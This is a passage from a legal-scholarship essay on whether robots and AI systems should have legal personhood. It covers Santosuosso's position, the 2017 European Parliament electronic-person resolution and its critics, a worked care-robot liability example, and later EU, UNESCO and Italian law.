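Santosuosso does not apply this advice to legal status, and it fits some proposals better than others. A legislature could introduce compulsory robot insurance and change it after five years with little harm to anyone. But if it had granted rights to a machine because the machine was conscious, withdrawing them after a review might harm the being they were meant to protect. Public unease would also be a bad reason to refuse such rights, because it arises from unfamiliarity, as did the doubts about the Fuegians that Santosuosso describes.

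### Whether the law needs consciousness

One reply to arguments from consciousness is that legal status does not require it, since companies have legal status without being conscious. *The moral consideration of artificial entities appendix*, a catalogue of research published by the Sentience Institute, summarises a similar argument from a 2006 work by Torrance. Torrance noted that on some views full moral status requires consciousness, but held that artificial agents without it could still come to have responsibilities and even "rights, of sorts", for example by owning property.

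This is correct as a point about law, but the reply works only for rights that serve other people's purposes. A right not to be made to suffer would be pointless for something that cannot suffer, even if it could manage a bank account well. Consciousness is therefore better understood as a reason for certain rights than as a condition for every legal status.

According to the same catalogue, Wareham argued in 2013 that an artificial agent capable of reflective self-control would have moral status equal to a person's, and that psychological testing could help to detect this capacity. This would make cognition sufficient, contrary to Sunstein's suggestion. Using tests would be a practical advantage, but it would again raise the problem of humans who fail them.

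The other reply is that nobody can establish whether a machine is conscious. Vize argued in 2011 that the methods people use to recognise consciousness in one another are unreliable for machines, and that people should therefore remain agnostic. For example, people normally take "I am in pain" as evidence of pain, but a system trained on human writing can produce the sentence because people have written it so often. The sentence is then weak evidence that the system is in pain, and a denial that its developers had trained it to give would be weak evidence that it is not.

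In a 2014 work, Torrance accepted that consciousness is difficult to determine but held that it still matters, because the moral status of artificial agents depends on whether they can be satisfied or suffer. This is compatible with Vize's point, which concerns what people can know. If a machine does suffer, uncertainty about it does not make the suffering unimportant.

The uncertainty is a serious obstacle for a court, though. The law avoids it with humans by granting legal capacity at birth, without testing anyone's mind. If it made consciousness the test for machines, the outcome of a case might depend on which theory of consciousness the judge's expert preferred. A mistaken ruling could leave a suffering being without protection, or prevent people from switching off a machine that feels nothing.

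Legislatures can respond to possible suffering without creating a legal subject. Many countries punish cruelty to animals but still treat animals as property. A law could similarly forbid makers and owners from treating machines in certain ways if there were serious evidence that the machines were conscious.

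## Electronic personhood, its critics and where Santosuosso stands

### Santosuosso and the 2017 resolution

Santosuosso is not known to have argued for or against Parliament's electronic person in any article, interview or lecture. He is most likely to have done so in *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto* (2020) or *Decidere con l'IA* (2024), his book with Sartor, because both came after the resolution and discuss AI and law at length. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Santosuosso, 2022) lists no publication devoted to the resolution.

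Two texts that might look like answers to Parliament predate its vote. Santosuosso wrote a report on robotics and regulation with Bottalico and others for the European project RockEU, and in notes to the 2021 article on coevolution he dates it to June 2016. He dates his chapter with Bottalico on autonomous systems to January 2017, a month before the vote.

His later articles discuss related questions but not personhood itself. In the coevolution article, he criticises the comforting view of machines as simple instruments under human command, because it overlooks how they change people's thinking and behaviour. This criticism need not imply that machines are more than things, since things also change their users, as the printing press did. In the same article, he also considers safety regulation as a way for humans to domesticate machines.

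In another article from the same year, *Intelligenza artificiale, conoscenze neuroscientifiche e decisioni giuridiche*, Santosuosso (2021) reuses material from the 2020 book to separate intelligence from computing power. He cites the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that a machine can win at Go through experience without understanding what it is doing. Santosuosso remarks that nobody speaks of "artificial printing" or "artificial electricity", and he thinks "capacità computazionale delle macchine" (the computing capacity of machines) would be a more exact name for AI.

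The tone here is more skeptical of machine intelligence than the 2017 chapter's subtitle, "Why Intelligence Matters". The two are compatible, since a machine can process information without understanding it. Neither settles whether machines should have legal status, because companies have it without understanding anything.

### The case against the electronic person

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and other fields sent the European Commission an open letter opposing electronic personhood. They argued that Parliament had overestimated the abilities of even the most advanced robots and had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and unpredictability. They also argued that no existing model of legal status would suit a robot.

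If robots were modelled on natural persons (human beings), they would hold human rights, such as the rights to dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship, which the signatories thought would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. If they were modelled on companies, there would have to be humans behind them to represent and direct them. The third model was the trust, in which a trustee manages property for somebody else's benefit. The signatories found it extremely complex and thought it would not solve the problem of liability. It would still need a human trustee as a last resort.

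The company argument is the strongest of these, and Morotti makes much the same one. The human rights argument holds against full human status, but Parliament's text gave robots no rights. The point about the trustee could even count in favour of a trust, since most critics want a human to remain responsible. Together, the objections show that no existing status fits a robot without changes, but they don't rule out a legislature writing a new one, consisting of a single duty and a sum of money to meet it.

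The letter's technical objection resembles Santosuosso's 2021 doubts about whether machines understand anything, although AI systems have become far more capable since the experts wrote it. Its warning about human rights concerns the question in the title of his essay on the human rights of artificial entities. Its objections to using the company or the trust as a model for robot personhood concern only personhood as a legal device, so he could accept both and still call a robot a non-human agent.

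Other critics were more worried about money. On 31 May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society groups in the EU, opposed any legal status for robots or AI. *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* (Pizzetti, 2025) quotes its warning of "an unacceptable risk of moral hazard". Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the cost.

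Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant developed this worry in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accept that a legislature can make a machine a legal person, and that it could grant some rights and duties without others. They object that people could use the machine as a liability shield. A company could put a risky activity in the machine's name, keep the profits, and leave victims to sue a defendant with little money and no fear of punishment. They conclude that the difficulty of holding such a person to account outweighs any moral interests the status might protect.

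The argument is persuasive where the law releases the people behind the robot from liability, but much weaker where they remain liable. It applies to personhood as a way to assign liability, not to Santosuosso's account of autonomy. It has some affinity with his later demand that people control a machine's purposes, because a maker with little to lose has less reason to check those purposes, but he does not draw that connection himself.

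### Who pays for an accident

In a hypothetical case, a care robot in a nursing home drops a patient, whose treatment, care and lost earnings come to 800,000 euros. A fund in the robot's name, paid for by its maker, holds 500,000 euros.

Under product liability, the robot owes nothing, so its fund is not used. The patient claims from the maker under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The patient still bears the burden of proof, but a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. When judging whether the robot was defective, the court also considers the effect of the robot's ability to keep learning after sale.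 If the patient wins, the maker pays all 800,000 euros.

The claim can also fail if the court finds no defect, or if the maker shows that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Some member states may exclude this defence.

If the robot is an electronic person liable only up to the amount in its fund, and the law releases the maker from liability, the patient receives 500,000 euros and bears the other 300,000, even if the maker was careless. If the maker remains liable, the patient collects 500,000 euros from the fund but has to win the product liability case to recover the rest from the maker.

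| Legal rule | Robot's fund pays | Maker pays | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability, claim succeeds | 0 | 800,000 | 0 |
| Product liability, claim fails | 0 | 0 | 800,000 |
| Electronic person with capped fund, maker released | 500,000 | 0 | 300,000 |
| Electronic person, maker still liable, claim succeeds | 500,000 | 300,000 | 0 |
| Electronic person, maker still liable, claim fails | 500,000 | 0 | 300,000 |

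These figures leave out the nursing home, which might be liable under national law if its staff used the robot badly.

The electronic person helps this patient only when the product liability claim fails. Then 500,000 euros is much better than nothing, and this is the kind of gap that worried Parliament in 2017. But an insurance policy for the same amount, payable without proof of a defect, would help the patient just as much without making the robot a legal person.

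The capped fund harms patients who could have proved a defect and recovered everything. Parliament seems to have foreseen this. In paragraph 52 of the resolution, it insisted that, except for damage to property, a future law should not restrict compensation merely because a "non-human agent" caused the harm. Santosuosso uses the same term. A capped fund for injured patients would be hard to reconcile with that paragraph, so the liability shield objection applies better to one possible version of the electronic person than to everything Parliament asked the Commission to study.

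### Narrower forms of legal status

Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher in Turin, rejects full legal personhood for robots in the foreseeable future but thinks the debate has confused it with legal agency. A legal agent can create rights and obligations for others without being a legal person itself. In *Vital, Sophia, and Co.* (2018), Pagallo urges legislators to consider new forms of accountability for what AI systems do in contracts and business, especially where responsibility is spread among many people. Pizzetti places him among the writers who take a functional view, who care less about the nature of AI than about whether giving it a particular legal role is useful.

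Pagallo had already proposed such a role in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). Roman law generally treated slaves as things, but a slave could trade with a limited sum called the *peculium*. In Pagallo's version for robots, the owner would set aside a sum to guarantee the robot's dealings, and people who made contracts through the robot could claim only up to that amount.

This fund is capped too, but the complaint about the one in the care robot case has less force here, because a business that trades with a software agent can look up the size of its fund and refuse the deal or ask for a higher price. The patient in the nursing home made no such choice. A *peculium* is therefore a sensible idea for contracts but a poor one for injuries, unless somebody else is liable for any damages above the cap.

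Among the critics' arguments, Pagallo's distinction is closest to Santosuosso's reasoning. In the Munich slides, Santosuosso and Bottalico also separate being an agent from having e-personhood. But Pagallo wants the law to give agency definite effects in contract, whereas Santosuosso and Bottalico use "agent" for entities whose actions matter for responsibility. This similarity doesn't mean that Santosuosso would accept a robotic *peculium*.

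Claudio Novelli, Giorgio Bongiovanni and Giovanni Sartor offer a fuller theory of limited status in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI* (2022). They understand legal personality as a link between certain facts and a set of legal effects. For example, once a child is born or a company is registered, it can own property and owe debts. On this view, lawmakers have to decide which facts should trigger which effects, and why, rather than look for a hidden quality of personhood in a machine.

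The theory makes partial status easy to understand, because a legislature could attach two or three effects to a class of machines and leave out the rest. It also explains why the example of the company is inconclusive, since the reasons for grouping certain effects in a company may not hold for a robot. As Pizzetti summarises them, Novelli and his co-authors hold that personality for AI could serve specific regulatory purposes. They do not conclude that every sophisticated AI system ought to be a person. Anyone proposing personality for AI would have to name the purpose and show that insurance or the ordinary law of agency does not already achieve it.

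Santosuosso co-wrote a book with Sartor, but that does not make him a supporter of the 2022 theory, which he did not sign. The theory affects his reasoning mainly by making the classification of machines less important. Under it, a landmine and a facial recognition system could have the same status or different ones, depending on the purpose of the status.

Liability may be a poor justification for electronic personhood. Ruffolo (2020), in *Il problema della "personalità elettronica"*, separates the duties of an AI system, including direct liability to injured people, from the rights or protections it might have. He thinks the problem of duties is often overestimated. The care robot case supports this view, since an insurer could pay the patient as well as an electronic person could.

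Ruffolo's division leaves rights as the harder half of the problem, which Santosuosso raised in the human rights essay. A robot's fund has no bearing on its rights, because a fund of any size would neither give the robot interests of its own nor justify ignoring any it might have.

### The law after 2017

EU institutions soon moved away from the electronic person. In a November 2019 report, an expert group advising the Commission on liability found that harm from even fully autonomous technologies can generally be reduced to risks attributable to people or to existing legal persons such as companies. Where it cannot, the group preferred new laws directed at individuals over creating a new category of legal person.

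Parliament changed position on 20 October 2020, stating in its recommendations on civil liability for AI that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". Pizzetti calls this a political volte-face. It was a clear retreat, but his term is slightly too strong, since in 2017 Parliament had only asked the Commission to study the idea among other options. Parliament now proposed instead that operators of high-risk AI systems should be liable without fault and carry insurance, up to two million euros for death or injury. If that proposal had become law and covered the invented care robot, its operator would have owed the patient the full 800,000 euros.

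On the same day, Parliament adopted a separate resolution on intellectual property, opposing legal personality for AI because of its effect on incentives for human creators. Santosuosso and Bottalico had listed four candidates for the rights in a machine's work, and Parliament's position goes against one of them, the intelligent agent itself.

UNESCO's advisory commission COMEST, which Santosuosso later joined, took a similar position. In a September 2017 report, it objected to calling robots or algorithms persons, even in legal language, as long as they lack qualities such as free will, intentionality, self-consciousness and a sense of personal identity. This reasoning would also rule out legal personhood for companies, which the law calls persons even though they lack minds of their own. The objection would also no longer apply if a machine acquired those qualities. Because the report predates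 Santosuosso's membership, it is not evidence of his opinion.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in November 2021, has no such condition. It advises states that ultimate responsibility must always lie with natural or legal persons and that AI systems should not have legal personality. The text is a compromise among governments, and Santosuosso's part in the negotiations does not show that he proposed or agreed with this advice.

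The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives AI systems no legal subjectivity. It places duties on the companies that develop them and the organisations that use them, and deals mostly with preventing harm. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to deal with compensation. The directive would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. Like the Act, it treated AI as an object. The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal.

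The withdrawal makes the Product Liability Directive more important, but the directive covers only defective products. A patient harmed because a nursing home carelessly used a robot that worked as designed has to rely on national law. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a bad automated trade. These gaps concern which humans and companies must pay, and legislators can fill them without making the machine a legal subject.

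Italy has taken the same approach. Its AI law of 23 September 2025 gives AI systems no legal standing of their own, as Pizzetti points out. *Commentario tematico del Regolamento (UE) 2024/1689* (D'Amico, Balaguer Callejón and colleagues, 2026) covers the law alongside the AI Act.

### Why the question stays open

Despite this record, Pizzetti considers the question still open, partly because legislators in Europe or elsewhere may change their minds, and partly because the law has revised its categories before when technology made it necessary. His examples come from medicine. Italy's 2004 law on assisted reproduction treats the embryo as a subject with rights, though not as a person, and in 2015 the Constitutional Court held that an embryo cannot be reduced to biological material. A 2020 law protects the bodies of people who have donated them to research. In his reading, both the embryo and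 the donated body have a limited legal subjectivity that falls short of personhood.

He also finds that none of the main approaches settles the problem. An ontological approach reserves personhood for humans and organisations made up of humans, but the law already recognises companies without natural minds and infants who cannot reason. A legalistic approach allows the law to recognise anything as a person, but leaves practical questions unanswered, such as where a robot would get money or how anyone could punish it. Under a pragmatic approach, the decision depends on what would benefit society and the economy, which can be argued either way. Making a robot first in line for liability for the damage it causes might spare victims a long search among maker, programmer and seller, but a dangerous robot might need restrictions incompatible with personhood.

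Pizzetti thinks all of these neglect human dignity. He argues that dignity belongs to human life and that robots must never have it. Otherwise judges would have to balance a robot's dignity against a human being's, and legislators would find it harder to justify special restrictions on robots. This is a good reason not to give robots the status of human beings, but it has little bearing on a bare capacity to hold a fund, because companies have legal personhood without dignity. Pizzetti distinguishes companies from robots on other grounds, arguing that companies are organisations of people while robots are artefacts that make decisions by themselves.

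Pizzetti therefore suggests a new category, "legal agentivity", for the most advanced robots and AI systems. It would rank below every human status and carry limited rights and responsibilities. He presents it as speculation and accepts that the law can go on treating robots as products. The proposal avoids the open letter's objection that no existing model fits. But Pizzetti does not specify which rights and responsibilities the robots would have, or who would fund them, so he does not yet answer the practical questions he raises.

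The cases in which states have appeared to recognise a robot or AI system as a person have so far changed little. Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to the robot Sophia in 2017, which Pizzetti regards as largely symbolic. In 2025 Albania gave a ministerial role to Diella, an AI system that began as a chatbot on the government's website. The Albanian constitution requires ministers to be eligible for parliament, and so to be adult citizens, which might suggest that Diella had become a legal person. But the presidential decree appointing the government leaves Prime Minister Edi Rama fully responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

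Pizzetti cites Santosuosso twice. He cites the 2014 essay on non-human agents when describing a robot's capacity to be an agent, and the human rights essay when mentioning limited rights and responsibilities for robots. The two also co-wrote a 2011 article on living and dying under the law. "Legal agentivity" sounds like Santosuosso's non-human agent with a legal status added, but Pizzetti doesn't attribute the proposal to anyone else, and he cites Santosuosso's essays only as related work.
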